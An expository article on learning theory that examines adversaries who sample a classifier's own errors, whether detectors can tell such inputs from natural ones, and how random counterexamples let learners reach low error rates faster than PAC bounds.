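# Adversarial examples drawn from a classifier's own errors, and whether learners can detect them

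## Classifier errors, an adversary that samples them, and what detecting means

A classifier is a program that assigns each input a label from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. An adversarial example is an input that someone has chosen or built so that a classifier mislabels it. Most research on adversarial examples, which took off in the early 2010s with work on image recognition, concerns attackers who slightly alter an ordinary input. A smaller line of theory considers an attacker who presents unaltered inputs, drawn at random from those the classifier already mislabels, with the same relative frequencies as in ordinary use. Researchers have given seemingly contradictory answers on whether a learner could detect such an attack, in good part because "detect" can refer to several different tasks.

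### The error set and how to sample from it

Take a space X of possible inputs and, for simplicity, two labels, +1 and −1. A probability distribution D over X describes which inputs turn up when no adversary is involved, and a natural input is a draw from D. The true labelling h gives every input its correct label. The classifier f gives every input the label that a learner has settled on. The error set contains all inputs on which the two disagree, and the error rate η is the probability that a natural input lands in it:

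η = Pr[f(x) ≠ h(x)], with x drawn from D.

The error distribution is D restricted to the error set and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If D is discrete, an input x in the error set has probability D(x)/η, and an input outside it has probability zero. Inputs in the error set therefore keep their relative frequencies. Suppose a spam filter mislabels one email in a hundred, and three quarters of its mistakes are newsletters labeled as spam. Then η is 0.01, and a draw from the error distribution is one of these newsletters with probability 3/4.

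To sample from this distribution, an adversary can simply draw natural inputs until f and h disagree on one. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, note that this procedure, known as rejection sampling, is equivalent to drawing from D conditional on a disagreement. Each draw succeeds with probability η, so the procedure takes 1/η draws on average. The filter above would require an average of 100 emails per mistake, and a filter that errs once in 100,000 would require 100,000. The procedure requires no access to the internals of f and no understanding of why f fails, but it does require the true label of every input drawn, so a person may have to read all 100 emails.

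### Two oracles and the strong adversary

Learning theorists often model a source of data as an oracle, a black box that returns a data point on request. Głuch and Urbanke (2021) use two oracles in *Adversarial Robustness*, the central paper on this attacker. The example oracle returns a natural input and its true label. The counterexample oracle takes a classifier f and returns a random draw from f's error distribution, or "yes" if f has an error rate of zero.

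The counterexample oracle derives from the equivalence query, which Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. In Angluin's protocol, a learner proposes a hypothesis, and the environment either accepts it or returns an input on which the hypothesis is wrong. The environment may return the least helpful counterexample available, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's oracle must draw one at random according to D. When there are only two labels, a counterexample also reveals the true label, which must be the one f did not give.

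Głuch and Urbanke define an adversary as a possibly randomized procedure A that takes a classifier f and an input x and returns an input A(f, x). They call A a strong adversary for f if, when x is drawn from the natural distribution, A(f, x) follows exactly the error distribution of f, so A can serve as the counterexample oracle. A more descriptive name is error-sampling adversary.

The definition allows the adversary one natural input per output. In the game that Głuch and Urbanke analyse, the learner sends a classifier, and the adversary may call the example oracle once before sending back one point. Rejection sampling yields the right distribution but needs about 1/η calls per point, which exceeds this limit. A strong adversary has to turn every natural input it receives into an error, including the 99 in 100 that f handles correctly, and has to produce the errors in the right proportions.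 They put no limit on the adversary's computation, however, and the definition does not rule out an adversary that already knows D and h, ignores x and samples errors directly.

The output does not have to resemble x either. Głuch and Urbanke motivate the definition by describing x as a challenge for which the adversary must find a "semantically indistinguishable" x′, roughly one that a person would take for the same thing. The formal condition does not require this. It constrains the distribution of the outputs, but not which x leads to which x′. An adversary that received a photograph of a cat and returned a misclassified photograph of a truck would qualify, provided that cats and trucks came out in the right proportions overall. The condition is also exact and specific to a particular f, so a procedure that samples one classifier's errors faithfully may miss half of another's.

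Most of the literature studies a quite different attacker, one that starts from a natural input x and searches nearby for an x′ that f misclassifies. "Nearby" usually means a bound on the size of the change, measured by the number of altered coordinates (the ℓ0 norm), the straight-line distance (ℓ2) or the largest change to any one coordinate (ℓ∞). Some researchers also allow rotations and shifts. Głuch and Urbanke regard all of these as proxies for semantic indistinguishability, which is hard to define formally, and they cite work by Tramèr and Boneh from 2019 arguing that defences often overfit to one set of perturbations and remain vulnerable to the rest. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, make the more practical objection that spammers trying to get explicit images past a filter use methods such as laying a large coloured rectangle over the picture, and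 make no effort to hide the change.

Adding a small, carefully computed perturbation to a photograph may create an image that D would practically never produce, however close it is to a natural photograph. A sampled error is always something that D produces, but it may be far from the input that the adversary received.

An unrestricted attacker does not give a workable model either. Both papers observe that an adversary who has found a single error x′ can submit it repeatedly, and f is then wrong every time, however accurate it is on natural inputs. Głuch and Urbanke regard this case as degenerate, because the defender can put x′ on a list of suspicious inputs. The adversary might then add a little random noise to x′, the defender would learn to recognise the noisy versions, and an arms race would follow. Their strong adversary is meant to avoid this race by favouring no error over another,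 so that the defender has no pattern in the attacker's choices to learn.

### What a learner can know about the true labelling

A defender's chances depend on how much it has learned about h. The standard model of this learning is PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. The learner is given a hypothesis class, a set of candidate labellings, but not h or D. It receives m labelled natural inputs and must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a classifier with an error rate of at most ε. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015) defines the sample complexity as the smallest m for which some algorithm succeeds on every distribution and every true labelling in the class.

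In the realizable setting, h belongs to the hypothesis class, so the class contains a perfect candidate. Głuch and Urbanke assume this throughout, and Goldwasser and colleagues assume it for their main results. In the agnostic setting, the learner instead tries to do nearly as well as the best available candidate. According to the history in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (2026), the required number of examples grows in proportion to 1/ε² in the agnostic setting and roughly in proportion to 1/ε in the realizable setting.

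The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension d measures the size of the hypothesis class. A class shatters a set of points if, for every way of labelling them +1 or −1, some member of the class produces that labelling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, an interval on a line can label the points inside it +1 and the points outside it −1. Intervals can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points without the middle one, so d is 2.

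The quantity d matters because of what *Tight Sample Complexity of Transformers* (2026) calls the fundamental theorem of statistical learning. A class is PAC learnable exactly when d is finite, and in the realizable setting the sample complexity lies between the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε and the order of (d log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. Steve Hanneke later closed the gap, so that about d/ε labelled examples suffice for a fixed δ. The 1/ε factor arises because, as in rejection sampling, a learner whose classifier already has error rate ε must wait for about 1/ε natural examples before it sees one that the classifier gets wrong.

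These guarantees are worst-case and describe modern practice only loosely. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* that deep neural networks are such a rich class that standard PAC bounds often fail to explain how well they perform.

### Senses of detection

A detector is a rule that flags inputs, or batches of inputs, as likely to come from an adversary. Similar-sounding results about detectors can concern quite different rules.

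Some detectors judge one input at a time and others judge a batch. Judging a batch can expose an adversary that repeats a single error, because x′ may be a natural email on its own, but a thousand copies of it look odd. Goldwasser and colleagues describe such inputs as normal individually but suspicious as a group. A batch also allows weak evidence to add up. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (Gluch is the Głuch of the earlier papers), attach a flag to each input and compare flag rates, the share of inputs flagged in the adversary's batch and in a natural one. Suppose a rule flags 2% of natural inputs and 6% of an adversary's. A single flag is weak evidence, but in a batch of 1,000 the rule flags about 20 inputs if the batch is natural and about 60 if it is the adversary's, a difference that rarely arises by chance. In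 the 2024 paper by Głuch and colleagues, the defender instead gives a single verdict on the whole batch. It must accept natural batches and reject any batch on which its classifier errs too often.

The order of moves also matters. In one protocol of Gluch and colleagues, the defender publishes its classifier and its flagging rule, keeping secret only a string that the rule uses, and the attacker then designs a batch knowing both. Security researchers call such an attack adaptive. In a second protocol, the defender also publishes first but can do more computation on its answers after the batch arrives. In a third, the attacker must send the batch without seeing any model. The set-up of Goldwasser and colleagues resembles the second. Their learner fixes a classifier, an adversary with full knowledge of it picks the test inputs, and the learner then uses the unlabelled test inputs and its training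 data to decide which inputs to answer and which to abstain on.

An error-sampling adversary gains nothing from reading the detector's rule, because D, f and h alone determine the distribution of the adversary's outputs. Moving second still helps the defender, since the batch that arrives is a sample from the error distribution, but the batch is unlabelled and the defender does not know that it consists of errors.

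The last difference is in what the detector knows and how much it can compute. Głuch and colleagues use the standard guessing game to define "cannot tell apart". A sender flips a fair coin, draws an input from one of two distributions according to the result, and passes it to a distinguisher, which guesses the result. Blind guessing wins half the time, and the distinguisher's advantage, γ, is how much its chance of winning exceeds one half. Two distributions are computationally indistinguishable, for a given resource bound, if no distinguisher within the bound has more than a negligible or otherwise stated advantage. The bound here is on the size of a Boolean circuit, meaning the number of logic gates it uses, which stands in for running time. Two distributions can be indistinguishable in this sense even if they have almost no inputs in common. Modern encryption relies on this, because someone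 with the key can easily read a message that looks like noise to everyone else.

### How far errors lie from natural inputs

The game of guessing whether an input is natural or a sampled error has an exact solution when knowledge and computation are unlimited. The solution depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Bshouty (2020), in *Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing*, proves that conditioning a distribution on an event W moves it by a total variation distance of exactly the probability that W does not occur. The error distribution is D conditioned on the error set, and a natural input falls outside that set with probability 1 − η, so the distance between the two distributions is 1 − η.

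Let E be the error set. The error distribution gives E probability 1 and D gives it probability η, so the two differ by 1 − η on E. They differ by no more than this on any other event. For any event A, let a be the probability under D of the part of A inside E, and b the probability under D of the part outside. Then D gives A probability a + b, and the error distribution gives it a/η. The second exceeds the first by a(1/η − 1) − b, which is at most 1 − η because a is at most η. The first exceeds the second by b − a(1/η − 1), which is at most b, and b is at most 1 − η.

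This distance determines how well the best possible detector can do on a single input. *Secure Distributed Hypothesis Testing* (2026) proves that a detector's probabilities of being correct on each of the two sources sum to at most 1 plus the total variation distance. Here that maximum is 2 − η, and a detector that flags exactly the error set reaches it, because it flags every sampled error and passes a natural input with probability 1 − η. In the coin-flip game, this detector wins with probability 1 − η/2, or 99.5% of the time for the spam filter with a 1% error rate. *Product testing with single-copy measurements* (2025) likewise describes the distance as the largest bias achievable in telling two distributions apart.

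The detector's only false alarms are natural errors. It cannot avoid them without also missing sampled errors, because the two follow the same distribution. Batches remove this difficulty. A batch of q sampled errors has the distribution of q natural inputs conditioned on all of them being errors. That condition holds with probability η^q, so the distance between the distributions of sampled and natural batches is 1 − η^q, which is 0.9999 for the spam filter with batches of two emails.

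The more accurate the classifier, the further the distribution of its errors lies from the distribution of natural inputs. But the ideal detector has to know the error set, and a learner with two labels that knew its error set could flip its answers there and have no errors left to sample. A claim that sampled errors are undetectable therefore has to concern what a learner can know from its data or compute with its resources, rather than how close the two distributions are.

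There are four main positions on such attacks:

- Sampled errors look like ordinary inputs to the learner, because, as Głuch and Urbanke argue informally, a learner that could pick them out would know where its classifier fails and could already have improved it.
- Sampled errors teach the learner, which, by a theorem in the same paper, can reach a low error rate from random counterexamples with far fewer queries than the PAC bound requires of natural examples.
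- A learner can detect sampled errors in batches, since the method of Goldwasser and colleagues guarantees few wrong answers on arbitrary test inputs, and few abstentions on natural ones, whenever the hypothesis class has bounded VC dimension.
- For some tasks efficient detection is impossible, because, as Gluch and colleagues show under cryptographic assumptions, one attack can fool every defender within a resource bound while none of them can tell its inputs from natural ones.

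## The case that sampled errors look like ordinary inputs

Głuch and Urbanke reach this position by following the arms race over repeated and noisy errors to its end. The defender wins each round because the adversary's outputs have something in common besides being errors. If the adversary instead draws errors at random according to D, its outputs have in common only what f's natural errors already share.

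Sampled errors match natural errors by definition, but the defender must tell sampled errors from natural inputs in general, nearly all of which f labels correctly. Głuch and Urbanke call it "natural to assume" that the learner cannot do this, and support the assumption with an intuition rather than a proof. A learner that could pick out the sampled errors could find where f is wrong and change its answers there, but a learner that has settled on f has presumably already made every improvement it could find. This reasoning holds for a learner that can identify the error set exactly, but partial information about where errors lie may not be enough to correct them.

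Głuch and Urbanke also note that researchers have found it very hard to design defences against practical attacks. They take this as a sign that the attacks' outputs have no detectable structure apart from being errors. This is weak evidence, because a defence can also fail if its designers looked for the wrong structure.

### An attacker with a better classifier

The argument requires an attacker that can find f's errors when the learner cannot. Głuch and Urbanke describe an attacker that has trained a second classifier, g, with an error rate close to zero. If there are only two labels, exactly one of the classifiers is wrong whenever they disagree, and it is nearly always f. For example, if f errs on 1% of natural inputs and g on 0.01%, then f is wrong on at least 99% of the natural inputs where they disagree, and these disagreements include at least 99% of f's errors.

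This attacker does not need to know D. It receives a natural input x and searches the region of disagreement for the x′ closest in meaning to x. Głuch and Urbanke conclude that f is indefensible against such an attacker if its error set lies close in meaning to all of the data. But an attacker that always takes the closest error will overuse errors that lie near many natural inputs, so it is not quite an error-sampling adversary. Rejection sampling with g in place of the true labels would come closer to the right proportions. In the example above, it takes about 100 natural inputs per error, and none of them need labels.

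A defender that had g would use it instead of f, so the attack works only if the attacker has learned much more than the defender. Głuch and Urbanke make their security claims conditional on this not happening. They assume that the attacker cannot learn a classifier with a low error rate from few examples, and they compare this to cryptographers' assumption that particular problems are hard.

### What minimising loss rules out

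The closest formal support for the intuition comes from research on algorithmic fairness and complexity theory. This research concerns detectors of limited size, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's learner has limited data. *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves a theorem with much the same logic as "it would already have improved".

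Their theorem is about predictors that output a score instead of a label. The score p(x) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the label y is 1 (say, spam) rather than 0 (legitimate). A predictor is calibrated if about 90% of the emails with a score of 0.9 are spam, and likewise for every other score. Multicalibration extends this requirement to many groups of inputs at once. An auditor c is a function that takes an input and its score and returns a number between −1 and 1, so an auditor that returns only 0 or 1 picks out a group. A predictor is multicalibrated for a class of auditors, with slack γ, if every auditor c in the class satisfies

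|E[c(x, p(x)) · (y − p(x))]| ≤ γ,

where E denotes the average over natural inputs and their labels.

Suppose newsletters make up 5% of all email, the filter scores each one 0.9, and only 60% of them are spam. For the auditor that returns 1 on newsletters and 0 on everything else, the average is 0.05 × (0.6 − 0.9) = −0.015. If the class contains this auditor, the filter is not multicalibrated with slack 0.01. When a predictor is multicalibrated, no auditor in the class picks out a sizeable group of inputs whose scores are systematically too high or too low.

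Błasiok and colleagues use all neural networks with k nodes as auditors and all those with n nodes as predictors. They measure a predictor's loss as the average of (y − p(x))². They prove that, for any tolerance α and all but at most (k + 2)/α values of n, every n-node network whose loss is within ε of the lowest possible is multicalibrated with slack √(α + ε).

The proof uses what an auditor finds to improve the predictor. If the average for some auditor c is β, then adding β · c(x, p(x)) to each score, and cutting the result off at 0 and 1, lowers the loss by at least β². The corrected predictor is a neural network with n nodes for p, k for c and 2 for the cut-off. Because this network is larger than p, its lower loss does not contradict p being the best network with n nodes. But the lowest achievable loss starts at no more than 1, never rises as n grows and never goes below 0, so an extra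 k + 2 nodes can lower it by more than α at no more than (k + 2)/α values of n. At all other sizes, β is at most √(α + ε), because a larger β would mean that p was not within ε of the best n-node network.

The argument requires a class of predictors that can represent the corrected predictor. Logistic regression cannot, and Błasiok and colleagues note that the logistic model with the lowest loss may not even be calibrated. For neural networks, they remove the exceptional sizes by adding a small penalty for each node to the loss, which gives a multicalibrated network with at most (k + 2)/α nodes.

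Suppose f answers "spam" whenever the score is above one half. Its errors among emails with a score of 0.99 are then the legitimate ones. *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration* (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, 2023) proves that if small tests detect no miscalibration beyond ε among inputs with score v, then any slightly smaller test flags inputs labelled 1 and inputs labelled 0 at rates that differ by at most ε/(v(1 − v)). When ε is small enough, a small detector therefore cannot separate f's errors from its correct answers at the same score. This result comes closest to proving Głuch and Urbanke's intuition.

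However, the slack has to be very small. At a score of 0.99 the divisor is 0.0099, so a slack of 0.01 gives a bound above 1, which any two flag rates satisfy. Błasiok and colleagues average over all inputs, not only those with one score, which weakens the bound further. For the two results together to give a useful bound, γ has to be well below the share of natural inputs that are errors with the score in question, which is at most η. For a classifier with a 1% error rate, γ = 0.001 would be a reasonable target. This requires an α of at most one millionth, so for detectors with 100 nodes the theorem allows up to 102 million exceptional sizes.

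Even perfect multicalibration would not make errors look like natural inputs. Suppose an email filter is right 99.9% of the time on 90% of emails and 90% of the time on the other 10%, the doubtful ones, and its scores reflect this accurately. Its error rate is 0.09% + 1%, or 1.09%, and about 92% of its errors fall among the doubtful emails. A rule that flags every doubtful email therefore flags 10% of natural inputs and about 92% of sampled errors. Multicalibration permits this because the doubtful emails already have less confident scores. The rule does not help correct the filter, because reversing the filter's answers on doubtful emails would make 90% of them wrong. The theorem protects against detectors that try to tell errors from correct answers of equal confidence. Detecting sampled errors is easier because the detector can also use differences in confidence.

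Błasiok and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume unlimited training data and enough computation to get close to the lowest loss, and that they prove nothing about stochastic gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. The guarantee weakens for small groups, such as the errors of an accurate classifier. They knew of no experiment that measured how multicalibrated large networks are.

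### The hard-core lemma

Russell Impagliazzo proved a related result in complexity theory, the hardcore theorem, in 1995. Suppose that every circuit with at most s gates disagrees with the true labelling h on at least 1% of inputs. Different circuits may err on different inputs, but the theorem shows that much smaller circuits all do badly on one common set. *The Sample Complexity of Smooth Boosting and the Tightness of the Hardcore Theorem* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) states that for every γ there is a fixed set H, containing a constant share of all inputs, on which every circuit with up to about γ²s gates agrees with h at most a fraction 1/2 + γ of the time.

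Thomas Holenstein later showed that H can contain 2% of inputs, twice the assumed error rate. No larger share is possible in general, because a circuit that is correct outside H and guesses randomly inside it errs on half of H.

The known proofs again show how to turn a successful test into an improvement. If every sizeable set had a small circuit that beat chance on it, one could combine several of these circuits into one with s gates that is right on more than 99% of inputs, contrary to the assumption. This combination, which learning theorists call boosting, uses up gates, so the conclusion covers only circuits with far fewer than s gates. To hold circuits to 51% accuracy on H, the size limit has to fall by a factor on the order of 10,000. Blanc and colleagues proved that no proof can avoid this loss, because for some labellings that are hard for s gates, every set with a constant share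 of the inputs has a circuit with on the order of γ²s gates that reaches accuracy 1/2 + γ on it.

The lemma also assumes that h is hard for small circuits to compute, whereas Głuch and Urbanke's learner may lack only examples. If h is a simple rule, a small circuit computes it exactly and the lemma does not apply, however often a learner with little data gets it wrong. In their 2023 paper, Casacuberta and colleagues drop the hardness assumption. They divide the inputs into pieces on which small tests cannot tell the labels from tosses of a biased coin, and show that every large enough piece contains a hard-core set whose share of the piece is twice that of the rarer label. This still does not establish the claim for simple rules, because each piece may contain only one label, which leaves no hard core.

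The original lemma doesn't connect H to the errors of a particular classifier, but *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) does. The paper starts from a predictor that is calibrated overall and passes a weighted, less demanding version of the multicalibration test, and it uses the predictor's scores to build a hard-core distribution explicitly. Every input that the resulting classifier f gets wrong has weight 1, and the inputs f gets right have just enough weight to balance the errors with the same score. If 100,000 emails have a score of 0.99 and 1,000 of them are legitimate, those 1,000 errors have weight 1 each and the 99,000 spam emails have weight 1/99 each, so both groups have a total weight of 1,000. On the reweighted inputs, f is right half the time, and no auditor in the class predicts the labels noticeably better than chance.

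This hard core contains all of f's errors and an equal weight of correct answers given with the same confidence. But the lemma does not imply that the hard core resembles the rest of the inputs. Suppose a set H contains 2% of natural inputs, and f errs only inside it. A detector that recognises H would flag every sampled error and only 2% of natural inputs, even if no small circuit can predict labels inside H better than a coin toss.

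The lemma also leaves a gap because it covers predicting labels rather than spotting errors. A detector of f's errors can be used to predict labels by reversing f's answer on every input the detector flags. But the circuit that does this must contain f, which may have far more gates than the lemma allows. Multicalibration avoids this problem because its auditors receive the score, which determines f's answer.

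### In what sense the adversary is the strongest

Głuch and Urbanke call the error-sampling adversary "the strongest adversary for f" in their discussion, and more cautiously one of the strongest in their introduction. The stronger claim is defensible if one considers only adversaries whose every output is an error. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is a standard measure of how easily one can tell a distribution Q from D. It is the average evidence a detector knowing both distributions gets from one draw from Q. On the error set, D equals η times the error distribution, so for any Q that produces only errors, the divergence from D is log(1/η) plus the divergence of Q from the error distribution. The second term is zero only if Q is the error distribution. Error sampling therefore achieves the minimum divergence for an adversary that sends only errors, which is log(1/η) per input, or about 6.6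 bits when η is 1%.

An adversary that also sends natural inputs can be far harder to detect. It needs no new ability, because it receives a natural input each time and can return it unchanged. If it replaces only a share m of the natural inputs with sampled errors, the total variation distance between its outputs and D falls from 1 − η to m(1 − η). With m at 5% and η at 1%, the distance is 0.0495. The best possible detector then wins the game of guessing whether a single input came from the adversary 52.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% against pure error sampling.

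Mixing also makes batches less useful to the defender. In a batch of 100, the rule that flags doubtful emails flags 10 inputs on average if the batch is natural and about 92 if it consists of sampled errors. If only 5% of the batch is sampled errors and the rest is natural, the rule flags about 14, and roughly one natural batch in eight produces 14 flags or more by chance. In a batch of 1,000, the averages are 100 for a natural batch and 141 for a mixed one. Chance rarely produces a difference that large, so the defender can still catch the mixing adversary with enough inputs. When the fraction of sampled errors, m, is small, the number of inputs the defender needs grows roughly as 1/m².

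Mixing lowers the share of the attacker's inputs that cause errors. The filter in this example would get about 6% of the mixed inputs wrong, compared with 1.09% of natural inputs and 100% of sampled errors. An attacker that needs only a few errors to get through may accept this lower rate, but Głuch and Urbanke's definition excludes such an attacker because its outputs do not follow the error distribution.

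## The case that sampled errors teach the learner

An attacker who sends a classifier inputs that it misclassifies also supplies labelled data, provided that the learner finds out about the errors. For example, when a user reports that a spam filter got an email wrong, the learner can add the email to its training set with the correct label. Since the 1980s, theorists have studied how many of these counterexamples a learner needs before its hypothesis is right, and the number depends heavily on who picks them.

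### Worst-case and random counterexamples

Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, showed that a hostile teacher can choose counterexamples that reveal very little. Suppose exactly one of N items is special, and the learner has to find it by naming one item per query. Each hypothesis labels one item +1 and all others −1 (the class of singletons). If the learner names item g and the special item is c, the hypothesis mislabels both g and c. A teacher that always returns g as the counterexample rules out only one item per query and can force N − 1 queries. For the strings of ten binary digits, that is 1,023 queries.

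A teacher that picks between g and c with a fair coin returns c half the time, and c reveals the answer. The learner therefore makes at most two wrong guesses on average before it can name the special item. Braverman and colleagues use this example to show that the expected number of queries no longer grows with N.

Angluin also described another solution, which is to let the learner submit labellings from outside the class. The learner can then submit the majority vote of all hypotheses that fit the counterexamples so far. Any counterexample to this vote eliminates at least half of those hypotheses, so about log₂ N queries are enough even with a hostile teacher. For singletons, the learner can submit "every item is −1", because the only counterexample is the special item. But a majority vote may not be a usable hypothesis. Braverman and colleagues give the example of learning a ranking,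 where the majority may put A above B, B above C and C above A. They therefore require the learner to submit members of the class.

Angluin and Dohrn (2017), in *The Power of Random Counterexamples*, proved that random counterexamples compensate for requiring the learner to submit only hypotheses from a class of size N. If the teacher draws counterexamples from a distribution that the learner knows, the learner needs at most log₂ N queries on average, or about 20 for a million hypotheses. A hostile teacher can force the learner to make a number of queries proportional to N.

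Braverman and colleagues give a short proof of a bound of the same order. Suppose the learner guesses g, the target is c, and the teacher returns an input x on which they disagree. Of the hypotheses that fit all earlier counterexamples, only those that agree with c on x remain. Call the outcome bad if these are more than half. No hypothesis agrees with both c and g on x, so if x gives a bad outcome for guess g and target c, it does not for guess c and target g. A random teacher draws x in the same way in both cases, so the probabilities of a bad outcome in the two cases sum to at most 1. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, the learner can therefore randomise its guess so that, whatever the target is, at least half of the remaining hypotheses are eliminated with probability at least 1/2.

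### The Littlestone dimension

The number of hypotheses can greatly overstate the difficulty, as it does for singletons. A better measure is the Littlestone dimension, L, which can be defined by a game. An opponent presents inputs one at a time, lets the learner predict each label, and declares every prediction wrong. Some hypothesis in the class must fit all the labels declared so far. L is the largest number of rounds the opponent can guarantee, however the learner predicts. Formally, it is the depth of the deepest complete binary tree that has an input at every branching point and in which the labels along every path from the root to a leaf match some hypothesis in the class.

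For singletons, L is 1, because only one hypothesis remains once the opponent has declared some item to be +1. A cut-off on a line labels everything below it −1 and everything above it +1. If there are 1,024 possible cut-offs, L is 10, because the opponent can always ask about the middle of the remaining range. Both classes have VC dimension 1. For cut-offs anywhere on a continuous line, the VC dimension is still 1, but L is infinite.

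*Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression* (Chase, Freitag and Reyzin, 2023) proves that a learner restricted to a finite class needs at most 2L random counterexamples on average, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class. The VC dimension cannot replace L in this bound, because Angluin and Dohrn had shown that it gives a lower bound on the expected number of queries but not an upper one. *Bounds in Query Learning* (Chase and Freitag, 2019) restates Nick Littlestone's earlier result that a learner free to submit any labelling needs L + 1 queries against a hostile teacher. A restricted learner given random counterexamples therefore needs, on average, at most about twice as many queries as that unrestricted learner.

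Braverman and colleagues extend the bound to symmetric counterexample generators, a larger family of teachers whose choice would stay the same if the guess and the target were exchanged. Random draws are symmetric, and so is a rule that returns the first input on a fixed list on which the two disagree, such as the simplest one. The hostile teacher for singletons is not, because it always returns the item the learner named. A learner needs at most 2L + 1 queries on average against any symmetric generator that it knows, and every finite class has a symmetric generator that forces at least L/2. This generator follows the tree in the definition of L and returns the input at the point where the paths of the guess and the target separate. With a random target, each answer moves the learner down the tree by at most two levels on average.

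Feedback is often less informative than this. A user may flag an answer as wrong without giving the right one. With two labels, no information is lost, because ruling out one leaves the other. With k labels, Braverman and colleagues prove that the learner needs on the order of L · k · log k queries, and that for some classes it cannot do better. For a classifier with 1,000 categories, not being told the correct one multiplies the number of queries by about 10,000.

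These bounds all assume a finite class. Braverman and colleagues show why with singletons over the whole numbers, where a natural input is n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. In a finite class of singletons, the learner does well to guess the least probable remaining item, because the teacher is then at least as likely to return the special item as the guess. With infinitely many items, none is the least probable. If the learner guesses 20 and the special item is 40, the teacher returns 20 in all but about one case in a million, and for any sequence of guesses, some special item is improbable enough to keep the search going. Chase and colleagues found the same problem with a class of intervals. For countable classes, they restored a bound of roughly order L by assuming that the target is also random. The learner can then search a finite set of likely targets first and enlarge the set if that fails.

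The learner fails only at identifying the target exactly. If it guesses 20 when the special item is 40, it is wrong on about one natural input in a million, so its guess is accurate enough for most purposes.

### Approximate learning from random counterexamples

Głuch and Urbanke require only this weaker kind of success. Their learner must reach an error rate of at most ε. It does not know D, and it may submit and return any classifier. The hypothesis class can be infinite as long as its VC dimension d is finite.

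A learner can need far fewer counterexamples than natural examples, as when it learns a cut-off on a continuous line. Suppose natural inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and the learner starts with its cut-off at 0. All of its errors then lie between 0 and the true cut-off, and a random counterexample is equally likely to fall anywhere in this range. If the learner moves its cut-off to each counterexample, its error rate falls by half on average each time, so ten counterexamples bring the expected error rate below 0.001. A learner that sees natural examples, and puts its cut-off at the highest one labelled −1, needs about 1,000 to do as well.

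The general bound for natural examples is about d/ε. Some tasks require this many, and the standard argument for this uses rare inputs. Suppose there are eleven inputs and the class can label them in every possible way, so d is 11. One of them makes up 99.6% of natural inputs, and each of the other ten has probability 0.0004. A learner has to guess the labels of the rare inputs it has not seen, and it gets half of these wrong. To reach an error rate of 0.001, it must see about five of the ten. This takes about 1,700 natural examples, only about seven of which are rare inputs. With more rare inputs or a smaller ε, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to d/ε.

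Random counterexamples avoid the waste, because each one is a rare input that the learner gets wrong. If the learner starts by guessing all ten labels, it will get about five wrong. After three counterexamples, about two will still be wrong, for an error rate of about 0.0008.

In both examples the learner can see how to use a counterexample without breaking anything it already gets right, but in general it cannot. Głuch and Urbanke first describe an ideal procedure that ignores this difficulty. Suppose f has error rate η. The learner requests on the order of d random counterexamples to f and looks for a hypothesis f′ in the class that labels all of them correctly. By the PAC bound applied to the error distribution, f′ is very likely to be right on at least half of f's errors, weighted by how often they occur. The Combine step then builds a classifier that uses f′ wherever f is wrong and f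 everywhere else, so its error rate is at most η/2. Repeating the procedure log₂(1/ε) times would reduce the error rate to ε with about d · log(1/ε) counterexamples in total.

However, the learner cannot carry out the Combine step, because it does not know where f is wrong. It also cannot simply use f′ on every input. The sample contained only f's errors, so f′ may do badly on the 99% of inputs that f gets right.

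### Clipped votes and reversed classifiers

Bshouty and Gavinsky worked on nearly the same problem in 2002. Their method was a form of boosting in which hypotheses trained on successive random counterexamples vote, and they showed that a learner could use it to reach a negligible error rate in polynomial time. Głuch and Urbanke found that applying this method directly gives a bound no better than d/ε, the same as for natural examples. They kept the vote but changed how the learner counts votes and what it trains on.

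In their algorithm, every input has a running total. The first hypothesis contributes +1 or −1, and each later one adds or subtracts 2, so the total is always odd. The current classifier gives each input the sign of its total as a label. The learner clips the totals, so that they never go above a limit B or below −B, and B grows in proportion to log(1/ε). One round works as follows:

1. The learner requests a sample of counterexamples to the current classifier.
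2. For each odd number v up to B, it makes a modified classifier by reversing the current labels of all inputs whose total is v or −v, and requests a sample of counterexamples to that.
3. It finds one hypothesis in the class that labels all of these samples correctly, and adds this hypothesis to the vote.

The first step finds the inputs that need correcting, and the second keeps the new hypothesis from causing too many errors on inputs that are already labeled correctly. Suppose 30% of natural inputs have a total of 5 or −5, and the current classifier labels nearly all of them correctly. The modified classifier reverses those labels, so it gets nearly all of these inputs wrong. If it also errs on 1% of inputs elsewhere, about 30 in 31 of its counterexamples are inputs with a total of 5 or −5 that the current classifier gets right. The new hypothesis has to fit these as well, so it can't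 vote wrongly on too many of them.

Clipping limits how many correct votes in a row it takes to fix an input that the vote gets wrong. In an ordinary majority vote, a sizeable group of inputs could collect wrong votes round after round, until correcting them would take more rounds than the learner has. With clipping, if B is 81, 41 correct votes in a row are enough to correct the vote on any input.

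Głuch and Urbanke prove that for every ε below 1/32 and every class of VC dimension d, this algorithm reaches an error rate of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ after

O((d + log(1/δ)) · log⁹(1/ε))

counterexamples, whatever D is. They call this an exponential separation from PAC learning, because the number of counterexamples grows with a power of log(1/ε), while the number of natural examples grows with 1/ε itself.

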